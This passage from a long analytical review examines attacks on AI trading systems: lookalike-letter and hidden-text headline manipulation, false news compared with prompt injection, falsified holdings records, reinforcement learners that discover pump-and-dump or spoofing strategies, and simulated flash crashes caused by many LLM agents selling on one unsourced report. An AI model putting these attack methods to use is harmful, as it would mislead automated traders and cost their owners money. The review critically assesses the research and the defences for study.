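Here Δ is the forecast price change, *s̄* is the average news score over the last seven days, and the weights *w<sub>p</sub>* and *w<sub>n</sub>* add up to 1. The system buys if Σ is above a threshold, bets on a fall if Σ is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash. From February 2024 to April 2025 it gained 19.22% on $1 million of starting capital, after trading costs. A version without news gained 7.9%.

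The attacker knows one of the ten stocks and can alter headlines about it on a single day, perhaps as a dishonest editor or by intercepting the news on its way to the system. One attack replaces letters in the company's name with lookalikes from another alphabet, so that the software no longer recognises the name. The other adds negative words that a web page doesn't display but a program still reads. Both altered headlines look unchanged to a person. The researchers simulated each attack separately for every stock and every day with at least one headline.

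With lookalike letters, the system failed to match 99.1% of headlines to the right company, compared with about 10% without an attack. Hidden text reversed the sign of the sentiment score for 65.6% of headlines. This figure understates the effect, because headlines that were already negative could only become more negative. On one day with nine headlines about Nvidia, seven changed from positive to negative and the other two became more negative.

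Lookalike letters lowered the final return by an average of 3.67 percentage points, and hidden text lowered it by an average of 3.18. The largest drop with either method was 17.7 points, from altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024. Using lookalike letters in Nvidia's headlines one day later raised the return by 4.58 points. All these figures are cumulative over 14 months, although they are labelled annual in the paper's abstract.

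### How can one day cost so much?

The average loss is too large to reflect the value of the missing news. Reading about ten companies for 14 months added 11.3 points to the return, but losing the news about one company for one day removed 3.67 points on average, almost a third of that gain. In the worst case, altering one day's headlines left the system with a gain of about 1.5%, less than it would have made with no news.

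Part of the explanation is that one changed trade affects all the later ones, as in the group's earlier experiment with altered prices. But chance knock-on effects should produce gains as well as losses, and here the losses were much larger. With lookalike letters, the average change was −3.67 points and the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, was 4.46, so total losses were about ten times total gains.

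The original run may also have been lucky, in which case almost any disturbance would lower the result. Alternatively, both attacks may have kept the system out of shares that were mostly rising. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has no harmless disturbance for comparison. Hidden text with positive words would be a useful one. If that also lowered the return by three points, the disruption would explain the loss, rather than the attacker's choice of words.

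### Nine other language models

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine language models in place of FinBERT. The table shows some of them, including FinGPT and FinLLaMA, which are specialised for finance.

| Model | Return without attack | Headlines matched, before | Headlines matched, lookalike letters | Scores reversed by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | 16.8% | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% |
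| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| O3 Pro | 16.5% | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 15.2% | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84.0% |
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 90.9% | 11.2% | 85.0% |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% |

OpenAI's O3 did best because it often detected the foreign letters and corrected them. The researchers credit its ability to reason before answering. That can't be the full explanation, since O3 Pro, which spends more computation on each answer, did much worse on both attacks.

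The most profitable models were also among the easiest to fool, but this is weak evidence of a trade-off between profit and robustness. Without an attack, the models' returns span only 4.3 points, and altering one day's headlines changed the FinBERT system's return by 4.46 points on average. A single run of each model can't rank them reliably when such a small change has so large an effect.

The trading losses for these nine models are also less certain than the matching results. With lookalike letters, the average change in return ranged from 0.5 points for O3 to 4.0 for FinGPT. But for all nine, the reported percentage of days affected equals the fall in headline matching to a tenth of a point. Since a day can have several headlines, separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely. The trading figures may therefore be projections from the headline results rather than results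 of full simulations.

The changes to an altered headline also have to survive any cleaning of the text before it reaches the model. Of four popular programs for collecting text from web pages, three kept hidden text and none standardised lookalike letters. Removing hidden text and standardising letters would not help against a false report written in ordinary words.

### News that is simply false

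*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tests such reports on an LLM trading agent. The agent receives a stock's recent price, its technical indicators, the agent's current holding and cash, and a passage of news. It decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The main version runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. The attacker can only post in public and knows nothing about the agent's model or instructions.

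The researchers compared false news with prompt injection, such as an instruction to ignore the agent's rules. They tried 25 false news items and 20 sets of instructions on 15 US stocks, ten times each.

| Attack | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One false fact | 79.1% |
| False technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that seem to agree | 61.6% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
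| Vague claims about market mood | 50.7% |
| All false news | 61.7% |
| All instructions | 13.8% |

A quarter of the instructions involved tools the agent didn't have. Excluding them raises the figure for instructions to 16.2%, still far below the figure for false news. Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the fact that an instruction to abandon the trading policy conflicts with the agent's task, while false news is the kind of input the agent is supposed to use under that policy. A model that resists prompt injection may therefore still be easy to mislead with false news.

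The 62% counts any change in the decision, even if only the number of shares changed. Such cases were 4.9% of all successes, so leaving them out would lower the figure to about 59% if they were evenly spread. Whether the decision changes in the direction the attacker wants matters more. In a further test with 22 kinds of invented event, the agent changed its decision in 543 of 990 runs. It did exactly what the attacker intended in 474 runs (48% of the total), and in another 60 it cancelled a purchase when the attacker wanted a sale.

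The agent never changed its decision in 150 runs without added text, so small random variations in the model's answers don't explain the result. The experiment didn't test harmless text, but the instructions are a rough substitute. The instructions had no effect on decisions about Apple and three other stocks, but changed more than half of those about Amazon and Nebius, a cloud-computing company. The agent may have been so close to trading those two that almost any extra text could have changed its decision.

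The evidence is also narrow despite the number of runs. All 6,750 runs in the main comparison start from the same 15 decisions on one trading day, and the repetitions are nearly identical. The success rate of false news ranged from 34% on Microsoft to 87% on Amazon and depended partly on what the agent had been about to do. False indicators changed 91% of planned holds but only 12% of planned purchases, because the real indicators already favoured buying. A false fact, by contrast, reversed every planned purchase.

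In a separate test, the agent already owned the shares, and false news changed none of its decisions. The agent was planning to sell anyway, so this wasn't resistance to the false news. The 62% therefore applies to an agent deciding whether to enter a trade, and we can infer little from it about an agent deciding whether to keep shares it owns.

False news that changes an agent's decisions doesn't always lose it money. Wang and Saxena gave the agent $10,000, plus the same amount in borrowing power, and had it trade six stocks separately over two months. With repeated false good news, it ended up with $1,309 more on average than with genuine news alone, mostly because one stock rose sharply. Repeated false bad news cost it $309 on average. Each false item led to about $16,000 of trades, but the test replayed historical prices, so it can't show what would happen if many agents traded on the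 same post.

### The missing source

Two short reports of misconduct by senior executives changed the agent's decision every time, on all 15 stocks. Wang and Saxena then reworded one of them, about an arrest. Removing either the source or the urgent wording lowered its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the alleged event was the same. Adding a phrase such as "unconfirmed" cut success rates by 60–80%.

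They conclude that the agent responds to outward signs of credibility rather than evidence it could verify. The drop to zero is striking, but it comes from one report on one stock, with five runs for each wording. The agent's behaviour is also partly reasonable, because a report without a source deserves less trust. But an attacker can easily add a source, and the agent can't tell whether that source exists or ever made the claim.

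The agent did check which company a report was about. News about one company changed only 7% of its decisions about another company's shares. A false report was just as effective among 240 other headlines as among 12. But none of the other headlines was about the same company, so the test doesn't show how the agent would handle a denial.

### Larger models and groups of agents

Wang and Saxena justify using a small model partly by its speed, since news loses its trading value within seconds or minutes. That argument doesn't fit their test, in which the agent uses daily prices and its orders trade at the next day's opening. Cost is a better reason, because an amateur who follows many stocks might well choose a cheap model.

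They also tried five of the strongest attacks on two larger models, using five stocks and three repetitions.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts (two reports) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Market mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| False indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Sources that seem to agree | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Average of the five | 65% | 44% | 45% |

The researchers conclude that a stronger model is no defence, because GPT-5 did no better on average than GPT-4o. But GPT-5 acted on false facts less than half as often, and the averages match only because it did badly on false indicators. The test used only five stocks, so neither difference is measured precisely. GPT-5 was also no longer OpenAI's latest model, since another benchmark had used GPT-5.2 seven months earlier. The results are therefore poor evidence about the best models available by late 2026.

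The way the researchers presented the false news also affected the results. In most of their tests, including the main one, it appeared under a label marking it as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic, ignored the labelled items. When the researchers placed the same items among the ordinary headlines without a label, it changed 46% of its decisions. Three other models, from OpenAI and Google, changed 60–72% of theirs. These figures come from 12 attacks that had worked best on the main agent, so they don't represent false news in general.

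Some trading systems divide the decision among several agents. Wang and Saxena tested three such arrangements on eight stocks, each with a trader agent that makes the final decision. In a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to the trader. In a star, three analysts work separately and another agent combines their views for the trader. In a debate, three analysts discuss the case for two rounds before the trader decides. False news changed 75% of decisions for a single agent, 28% for the chain, 9% for the star and 74% for the debate. The group figures use the single agent's decision as the baseline. Measured against each group's own decisions on genuine news, they are 31% for the chain, 10% for the star and 84% for the debate.

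Discussion gave no protection because the analysts persuaded one another and the trader took their agreement as confirmation. In the star, the false claim also reached an intermediate agent every time, but the trader received a cautious summary and usually didn't act on the claim.

The star's caution may also lead it to ignore true reports, a risk the experiment doesn't measure. Wang and Saxena point out that a false report can be worded exactly like a true one. If the star ignores a false report of an arrest nine times out of ten, it would ignore a true one just as often unless its other data differed. A real arrest would soon move the share price, and the analysts might notice. The researchers report almost no false alarms for the star, but the genuine news in that comparison included no comparable shocks.

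### Whose mistake is it?

Hidden text doesn't change the news itself, so the right response to the headline stays the same. With false news, such as a report that the chief executive has been arrested, cancelling a purchase would be sensible if the report were true, and many people would do the same.

Acting on a doubtful report can even be the better choice. Wang and Saxena give 6% as the typical fall in a share after a finance chief leaves suddenly. Suppose a trader is about to buy a share that should otherwise gain 0.5%, and a report of such a departure appears before the price has reacted. If the report is true with probability *p*, the expected gain from buying is

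$$0.5\%\,(1-p)-6\%\,p$$

This is negative when *p* is more than 0.5/6.5, or about 7.7%, so a trader is right to cancel the purchase even if the report has only a 10% chance of being true.

The calculation requires *p*, which attackers can lower by publishing more false reports. Even a better language model couldn't work out the new value from the wording alone. That takes information about who published the report and whether anyone else has confirmed it, and Wang and Saxena's agent had no tools to check either. False facts therefore succeed mainly because the system doesn't check its sources, which is the designer's responsibility.

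Other results reflect failures of the model itself. GPT-4o-mini often acted on text that carried a warning label, and it sometimes accepted false indicators even though the real ones were in the same prompt. GPT-4o, given the same information, rejected the false indicators every time in the smaller test. The size of the trades is due to the system's design, which let the agent commit about 80% of its buying power based on one unconfirmed claim.

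A fairer test would give the model a way to check reports, then show it true and false reports that are worded identically. A model that didn't check, or that disregarded what it found, would clearly be at fault. Wang and Saxena leave to future work a related test in which genuine reports contradict the false one.

### False news and false records

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) compared false news with attacks inside the trading system. They gave each agent $5,000 to trade about 100 large Nasdaq stocks during October 2025, with no fees. An "adaptive" agent chooses which tools to use and when, while a "procedural" agent always follows the same steps of analysis, decision and execution.

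| Condition | Adaptive agent's return | Procedural agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.81% | 0.91–0.99% |
| Genuine news added | 11.59% | Not reported |
| False news added | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| Altered instructions | 0.89% | 0.57% |
| False records of past trades | 1.88% | −0.17% |
| False report of current holdings | 9.83% | −61.02% |

The adaptive agent did 6.3 points worse with false news than with genuine news, but only 2.6 points worse than with no added news. Both differences are uncertain because the test covers a single month and the agent's bets were very concentrated. With genuine news, it once had almost 80% of its money in one stock.

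Yan and colleagues regard the procedural agent as fairly resistant to false news because its return under false news, 5.83%, was close to its normal return. But elsewhere in the paper, its return without an attack is 0.91% in one comparison and 0.99% in another. Either false news made the agent much more profitable, or the 5.83% should be compared with a baseline that the paper doesn't report. The agent did keep its money spread across more stocks, which limits the damage from any one false story.

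The heaviest loss came from false information about the agent's own holdings. The system kept reporting that the procedural agent owned shares it had already sold, so the agent kept selling, built up a large bet on falling prices, and lost 61% as the market rose. The same type of attack made the adaptive agent keep buying a stock that the system reported it didn't own, and its return went up. This attack requires access to the system itself, whereas false news only has to be published where the system will find it.

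In another test, a compromised data tool reported to the adaptive agent that Apple and Microsoft had each lost about 60% of their value, then that they had recovered. The agent bought both and sold them the next day. A day later, its notes still listed the Apple shares it had sold. This error concerned its own trades, not the news, and might also occur without an attack.

### Steady scores from inactive models

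A system can also look robust because it hardly reacts to anything. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *TraderBench*, which tested 12 language models on cryptocurrency trading. They altered the price data rather than the news, but the same problem could affect a test with headlines. Each model traded on the original prices and on three altered versions: one with random noise, one with false breakouts and altered trends, and one with false signals aimed at common trading strategies. A score out of 100 combined total return, return relative to risk, the share of winning trades and the largest loss from a peak.

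Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34 under all four conditions. Yuan and colleagues think these models probably traded very little or bought and held, so there were almost no trading decisions for misleading prices to change. The group included Grok 4.1 Fast, which came second in the benchmark overall.

The other five models traded more actively. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored between about 46 and 49 in every condition, which is better evidence of robustness because they also did well on the original prices. Gemma 3 27B had the highest score on those prices, 62.7, but fell to 34.2 with random noise, compared with 55.2 with the deliberately false signals.

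GPT-4o scored better with the false signals (49.1) than without them (43.1). Yuan and colleagues suggest that it may have traded against the signals. But each model ran only once, so chance could explain the six-point difference, and perhaps much of Gemma's fall. Every model also received the same false signals, and an attacker who tailored them to one model might do more damage.

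## Do the attacks still work once the market reacts?

Some attacks still work once the market reacts, at least in simulated markets. False news can do far more damage there than in a replay of historical data, because hundreds of agents may sell the same share within minutes. The evidence on deceptive orders is weaker. Researchers have found that manipulation can be profitable in several simulated markets, but in most of them the deceived traders follow a formula or a fixed habit rather than using a neural network.

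Replaying old order books, as Goldblum and colleagues did, can't show whether an attack still works once the market reacts, because the recorded traders don't respond to the attacker's orders. In a live market, some traders might follow a decoy order and move the price in the attacker's favour, others might sell into it, and the victim might stop responding after a few losses.

### What a manipulator earns

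The expected profit from one attempt is

$$E = aG - bL - F - cP$$

Here *a* is the chance that the bait order fools the victim, and *G* is the attacker's extra gain on the real position if it does. The bait order trades with probability *b*, and the attacker loses *L* if it does. *F* is the expected extra fees, and *c* is the chance of paying a penalty *P*.

The table applies this to the order book from the first section, where the attacker wants to sell 300 shares and places a decoy buy order for 600. All the figures are invented.

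| Item | Assumption | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the real position | 40% chance of an extra 2 cents on each of 300 shares | +€2.40 |
| Loss on the bait | 1% chance of buying 600 shares at €9.98 and reselling them at €9.95 | −€0.18 |
| Extra fees | 1% chance of paying 0.1 cents a share on both of those trades | −€0.01 |
| Penalty | 1 in 100,000 chance of a €100,000 fine | −€1.00 |
| Profit | | +€1.21 |

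Small market reactions can eliminate this profit. If the victim starts to ignore half the decoys it used to follow, the profit falls to less than one cent. The attacker loses money if other traders sell into the decoy in more than about 7% of attempts. The decoy is also most likely to trade when the price is falling, which is when the attacker is already losing money on any unsold shares.

A backtest of the victim's forecasts gives at best a rough idea of *a*. The other terms depend on how people, software and regulators respond.

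### Algorithms that learn to manipulate

Some researchers place a learning algorithm in a market that responds to its trades, then check whether manipulation is the best strategy. An early example is *Learning Unfair Trading*, in which Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) model a trader who wants to build up holdings of two contracts while prices rise. The trader moves between a few positions on a small grid. One purchase is blocked because nobody is selling, but a spoof order can move the block elsewhere. From one position, spoofing cuts the number of steps needed to reach the target from four to two.

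When spoofing cost the same as an honest trade, it was among the best actions in most positions. It disappeared when the researchers raised its cost from 1 to 4.53 to represent a fine. It persisted even when a spoof shifted the block only 10% of the time, but at that rate most of the remaining spoofs were in positions where an honest order would have worked just as well.

The fine in this model applies to every spoof. If a regulator caught only one in 1,000, the fine would have to be 1,000 times as large to keep the expected cost the same, or about 3,500 times the cost of an ordinary trade. The model also isn't evidence that spoofing works, because the researchers wrote its effect into the rules. Neither the trader nor the victim in the model is a neural network.

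A later study uses a neural network as the manipulator. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, built a market in which a trade of *v* shares permanently moves the price by an amount proportional to

$$|v|^{0.1}$$

Ten purchases of one share therefore raise the price ten times as far as one does, but a single purchase of ten shares raises it only about 1.26 times as far. A trader can exploit this with a pump and dump, buying slowly to push the price up and then selling everything at once before it drops. An immediate trading cost that grows with the square of the order size limits the trader's gain.

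The network was trained on 500 simulated trading periods and then traded in 1,000 new ones. A rival method started with the market's formula but had to estimate its three parameters from 500 simulated trades. At medium volatility, the network made a small but statistically significant profit, while the rival lost money on average. With 5,000 trades, the rival still earned less than the network at medium volatility, but it earned more at low volatility.

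At high volatility, no method made a statistically significant profit, including two that were given the true parameters. This result matters most for a real manipulator, because the researchers based the high level on the price of Microsoft shares, and their "medium" level is less than a fifth of it. The network's average profit was still positive, but the results varied so much that it would have taken nearly 6,000 attempts, not 1,000, to tell that profit from luck.

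The network may also have discovered less than the paper's title suggests. The paper defines the reward so that the network scores points for buying, and a separate rule makes it sell everything at the end. Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the sign of the reward produces a network that sells first. Much of the pump-and-dump pattern therefore comes from the set-up, and the network mainly had to learn how much to buy. The network is also trading against a price formula that never adjusts to anticipate the final sale, and the model includes no penalties.

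Tsaknaki and colleagues also cite *Spoofing and manipulating order books with learning algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) for the risk that an algorithm trained only to make money will manipulate prices without anyone intending it. The weakness in that paper is the tendency of the next trade to follow the imbalance between the orders at the best buying and selling prices, so it is again not in a neural network.

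### How many orders could spoof a market?

*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) estimates how often real orders could have served as bait. The paper uses a small network, trained on orders from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, to forecast the range of likely price changes over the next second from the recent orders, their sizes and their distances from the best price.

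They then imagined a trader who wants to sell $100 of bitcoin at the best selling price and calculated

$$\Delta C = E[C_{\text{without bait}}]-E[C_{\text{with bait}}]$$

The cost *C* covers fees, the loss if the price falls far enough for the bait to trade, and the worse price the trader gets if the real order is still unfilled after one second. It excludes penalties. A positive Δ*C* means a buy order of that size and at that distance would have lowered the average cost of the sale. The same calculation applies in reverse to a trader who wants to buy.

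Between 4 and 7 December 2024, traders placed 8.6 million bitcoin orders of at least $4,500. About 31% of them had a positive Δ*C*, compared with 7% of orders of all sizes.

This doesn't mean that 31% of large orders were spoofs. The data don't identify the traders, and a market maker who places honest orders at several prices could easily trigger the rule. The gain may also be tiny. On a $100 sale, the largest saving is the five-cent fee for having to sell immediately, plus any small difference in price. An order counts even if it improves the result by a hundredth of a cent, so an expected penalty of one cent might remove many orders from the count. But a larger real order would raise the possible gain, and probably the percentage too.

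The flagged large orders were on average 0.075% away from the best price, compared with 0.041% for other large orders, and none was at the best price itself. Fabre and Challet take this as support for their method and as evidence against models of spoofing that consider only the best prices, but the formula already favours distant orders because they rarely trade within a second. Stronger evidence for the method is that the price moved three times as far in the expected direction after a flagged large order as after an ordinary one, though the average movement was only 0.0015%.

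Even that doesn't prove that the orders moved the price. Good news may lead a trader to place a large buy order just before the same news raises the price. A network trained on such data would learn that large buy orders precede rises, but a spoofer who placed one without any news might get no response. The only way to find out would be to place orders at random and measure the effect, which would come close to spoofing. The network in this study is a tool for the spoofer or the regulator to estimate the effect of orders. The victims would be traders on Coinbase, and nobody knows how many of them use neural networks.

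### Bubbles for trend followers

A manipulator may not need decoy orders if other investors buy simply because the price is rising. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes research by Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou on how well-informed AI speculators could exploit such "positive-feedback" investors. The speculators are reinforcement-learning algorithms in a simulated market. In this research, planning means choosing an action by working out how it will affect later events.

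In slides for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein (2026) describes how the algorithms learn to buy aggressively at the same time, creating a bubble, and then sell together, so that the price falls as in a crash. Each speculator's purchases make the price rise faster, so the strategy works better when others join in. In the accompanying paper, Goldstein warns that such behaviour can make markets less liquid and prices more volatile.

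This is a stronger test than a replay because the victims' purchases move the price. But the researchers define the victims as trend followers, so the attack exploits trend following rather than a weakness of neural networks. A neural network that had learned to follow trends might also be vulnerable, but it might learn from a few bubbles to sell earlier, as a person might.

### Fifteen designs and seven programs

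The most detailed simulation with neural networks as the targets is in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* by Wang and Saxena (2026), who also tested false news on GPT-4o-mini. The paper presents FARSIGHT, a set of criteria for judging how trading agents built on large language models cope with crashes and attacks. Wang and Saxena applied the criteria to published designs, checked the available code, and simulated hundreds of agents trading the same share.

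They began with 127 papers and kept 15 that describe a complete agent. They gave each design four ratings for its behaviour in a crash and five for its security. No design earned full marks on any crash measure, and 39 of the 60 crash ratings were the lowest possible. None of the papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model, and none describes both recording where a report came from and checking it against a second source.

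Waiting for the model can take a long time. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, needed more than four minutes for each decision in its fastest configuration. Most of the designs also share a source of information and a model family. According to their papers, 14 of the 15 read news and 12 use models from the GPT-4 family.

A low rating means only that the paper doesn't describe a safeguard. The ratings also involve some judgement despite their detailed rules, since a language model assessing the same papers disagreed with the human raters 53% of the time.

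Seven of the designs have public code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 audited each program three times, and the three audits agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. Claude had already seen the ratings of the papers, which may have influenced its audits. None of the seven programs enforces a limit on losses or holdings outside the language model. QuantAgent's code lacks the risk agent that its paper describes, and FinMem's cautious mode is switched off. ContestTrade and FinRobot run code written by the language model directly on the owner's computer, so a malicious headline could cause harmful code to run there.

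The programs scored better than the papers on 21 ratings and worse on three. Almost half of the improvements arose because the programs are research prototypes and none can send an order to a broker. Anyone who wants to trade real money with one has to add that connection and could add limits at the same time, and the broker may have limits of its own. The audit is therefore good evidence about what people would copy, but weak evidence about systems already in use.

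### One headline, 400 agents

Wang and Saxena tested how agents might behave in a crash by putting the language models GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash in charge of 300 shares. Each model saw 108 market situations three times and chose whether to buy, sell or hold. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that the US securities regulator was investigating the company. Luna sold in 77% of those cases, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time. They nearly always sold the whole position.

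The models also reacted to hoaxes that had once moved real markets. One was a false tweet about explosions at the White House, sent from the hacked account of the news agency AP in 2013. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, and many of its other answers mentioned the hack. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96%. This is another reason to distrust backtests of language models, because a model may resist an old hoax it has memorized but still act on a new one.

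The simulated market has one stock, worth exactly $100 a share, and runs for an hour. Selling pushes the price down, and "value traders" buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, with the agents' turns staggered. It buys or sells with the probabilities measured for its model. Wang and Saxena call a fall of at least 5% a flash crash.

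With DeepSeek agents, the false report caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results. With 400 agents, the price fell by almost 10% on average and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings. Without any agents, the same report lowered the price by 0.1%.

A short calculation explains most of this. When selling is steady, the price settles where the value traders buy as fast as others sell:

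$$\text{fall in dollars}\approx\frac{\text{shares sold per second}}{80}$$

The report reaches 14 in 15 agents, so 400 DeepSeek agents put about 112,000 shares up for sale within four minutes, or 467 a second. That lowers the price by $5.80. The rest of the fall comes from orders that happen to arrive close together, and from a rule that makes each sale move the price up to five times as far when the market is turbulent.

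The result also depends heavily on the value traders, who in the calculation know that the share is worth $100 and keep buying whatever the news. Real buyers might wait to learn whether the report was true, which would deepen the fall, or rush to buy at a 5% discount, which would limit it.

The attacker's profit could be much larger than a spoofer's. The attacker places no bait orders, so *b* is zero in the profit account. For example, a hypothetical attacker who borrowed 1,000 shares, sold them at $100 each before posting the report and bought them back at an average of $95 would make $5,000 before fees and the expected penalty. The simulation measures the losses of the agents' owners but not the attacker's profit.

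These agents are neural networks, but the attack is ordinary false news rather than a carefully computed perturbation. The damage comes from many agents selling everything at once.

### A crash without an attacker

Wang and Saxena also simulated a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes by someone other than the agents, with no false news. The sale lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the US flash crash of 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell by 17.3%.

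That result applies only to DeepSeek, one of the three models. With 400 Gemini agents the fall was 10.8%, and with Luna agents it stayed at 9.2%, because Luna didn't trade on price changes alone. DeepSeek tended to sell after a large fall if its position had already lost money. Its probabilities come from only nine answers in each type of situation, but this matters little here because the fall was usually between 15.8% and 18.1% when the researchers resampled the answers.

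They then added three controls. A halt blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%, and also caps its holding at 300 shares. The halt and the loss limit work outside the language model. A source check stops agents from acting on a report unless a second source confirms it. The table shows the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. The middle column shows results for a slower sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes.

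| Controls | False report | Slower sale | 2010-sized sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

With all three models, the halt and the loss limit together removed the crashes that the agents had caused or deepened. With a different kind of loss limit, a stop-loss that sold an agent's shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale pushed other agents over their own limits. The trading pause that US exchanges use didn't start in any of 300 runs with the false report, because it compares the price with a recent average, which fell too.

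A halt works especially well in this market because the value traders always bring the price back to $100. When the share's true value fell by 8%, the halt also stopped the agents from pushing the price well below the new value. But an attacker could trigger a sensitive halt deliberately. In a calm market, selling about 600 shares would lower the simulated price by 24 cents, roughly enough to trigger the halt. This could keep every agent out of the market for ten minutes at little cost to the attacker.

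### Order size, timing and similarity

Wang and Saxena changed many of their assumptions one at a time. The table gives some of the results for DeepSeek agents without controls.

| Version | Crashes after false report, 200 agents | Crashes after false report, 400 agents | Fall in 2010-sized sale, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |
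| Decision every minute | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
| Each agent on its own cycle of 1–10 minutes | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Report reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |

Splitting the orders makes a crash harder to cause but doesn't prevent one. With each sale split into four smaller orders, 200 agents were no longer enough to crash the market, but 400 still crashed it every time. Splitting had a larger effect on the 2010-sized sale, where it removed about three-quarters of the extra fall that the agents had caused. A good part of the 17.3% therefore comes from agents that sell 300 shares in a single order. Professional trading software usually splits large orders, though an amateur's agent might not.

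The result for the false report depends most on the assumption about timing. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 agents still crashed it in 97%. Even these cycles may be too short. The four-minute cycle in the main version is the time TradingAgents needs to make a decision, but such an agent may make only one decision a day. If 400 agents read the report at random times over a trading day of six and a half hours, they would sell about five shares a second, and by the calculation above the price would fall by only six cents. If they all traded at the opening, however, their orders would arrive much closer together than in the simulation.

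The false report can cause a crash even when the agents differ. Mixing the three models hardly changed the result, because all three usually sell on such news. Giving the agents five different instructions, such as to act as a day trader or a cautious retiree, protected the market from 200 agents but not from 400. Differences between agents might matter more when the right decision is less obvious. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. Those built on language models held differing beliefs, which made them less coordinated and harder to predict.

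The agents in these tests are still alike in two other ways. They all own the same stock, and they all paid the same price for it, although the researchers varied how much each agent held. When prices fall, DeepSeek sells mainly if it is losing money, so agents that had bought at different prices would probably not all start selling together.

The number of agents needed also grows with the size of the market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the AI-agent accounts that the US broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. But each of those 1,500 agents would need to hold about $30,000 of the same share. If 150,000 accounts were spread evenly over 3,000 shares, each share would have 50 agents, too few for a crash even in the smallest simulated market. Real investors crowd into popular shares, so those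 shares would have more agents, but they usually have deeper markets too.

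## Can trading models be made robust, and at what cost?

Researchers have made some trading models more robust, but mostly to changing markets rather than to attackers. When Nehemya and colleagues retrained their price-prediction models to resist altered prices, the attack's effect and the models' predictive skill both fell by about half. Similar training has made other models slightly more accurate, or reduced their losses in unfamiliar markets with almost no drawback.

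### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters *θ* to lower its average loss on recorded data. Adversarial training lowers the loss that remains after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

For each batch of examples, the software first holds the parameters fixed and searches for the changes *δ* that raise the loss most, usually with a few gradient steps. It then holds those changes fixed and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the right answers despite them. The two steps have to alternate because each adjustment can create a weakness that the old changes don't exploit.

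In a market, this protection can make a model miss useful signals. A model that learns to ignore the decoy order in the first section's example will also ignore the pension fund's genuine one, because the two look the same.

### Half the attack, half the skill

Nehemya and colleagues retrained their networks after adding the perturbation to some of the data and keeping the correct labels. When perturbed examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the percentage of "up" forecasts under attack fell from over 90% to about 70%. Accuracy on unaltered prices fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. Both figures would be about 50% by chance, so retraining reduced the attack's effect from over 40 percentage points to about 20, and the networks' advantage over chance from almost 20 points to just under 10.

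They conclude that adversarial training is unsuitable for trading, which goes further than their evidence. They retrained against one perturbation prepared in advance, without searching for a new one after each adjustment, so they didn't test the full procedure above. But the 70% may overstate how well the defence works, because an attacker who prepared a new perturbation for the retrained networks might do better.

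A network that learns to resist the perturbation has to rely less on comparing the latest price with its recent average. If the lost accuracy came from that comparison, as suggested earlier, it may not have been worth much.

### When the same method improves forecasts

In *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018) aimed to make a network forecast better on new data, using adversarial changes to imitate the randomness of prices. Their LSTM uses 11 indicators based on daily prices to predict whether a share will rise or fall the next day. The tests leave out days when the price moved by less than about half a percent.

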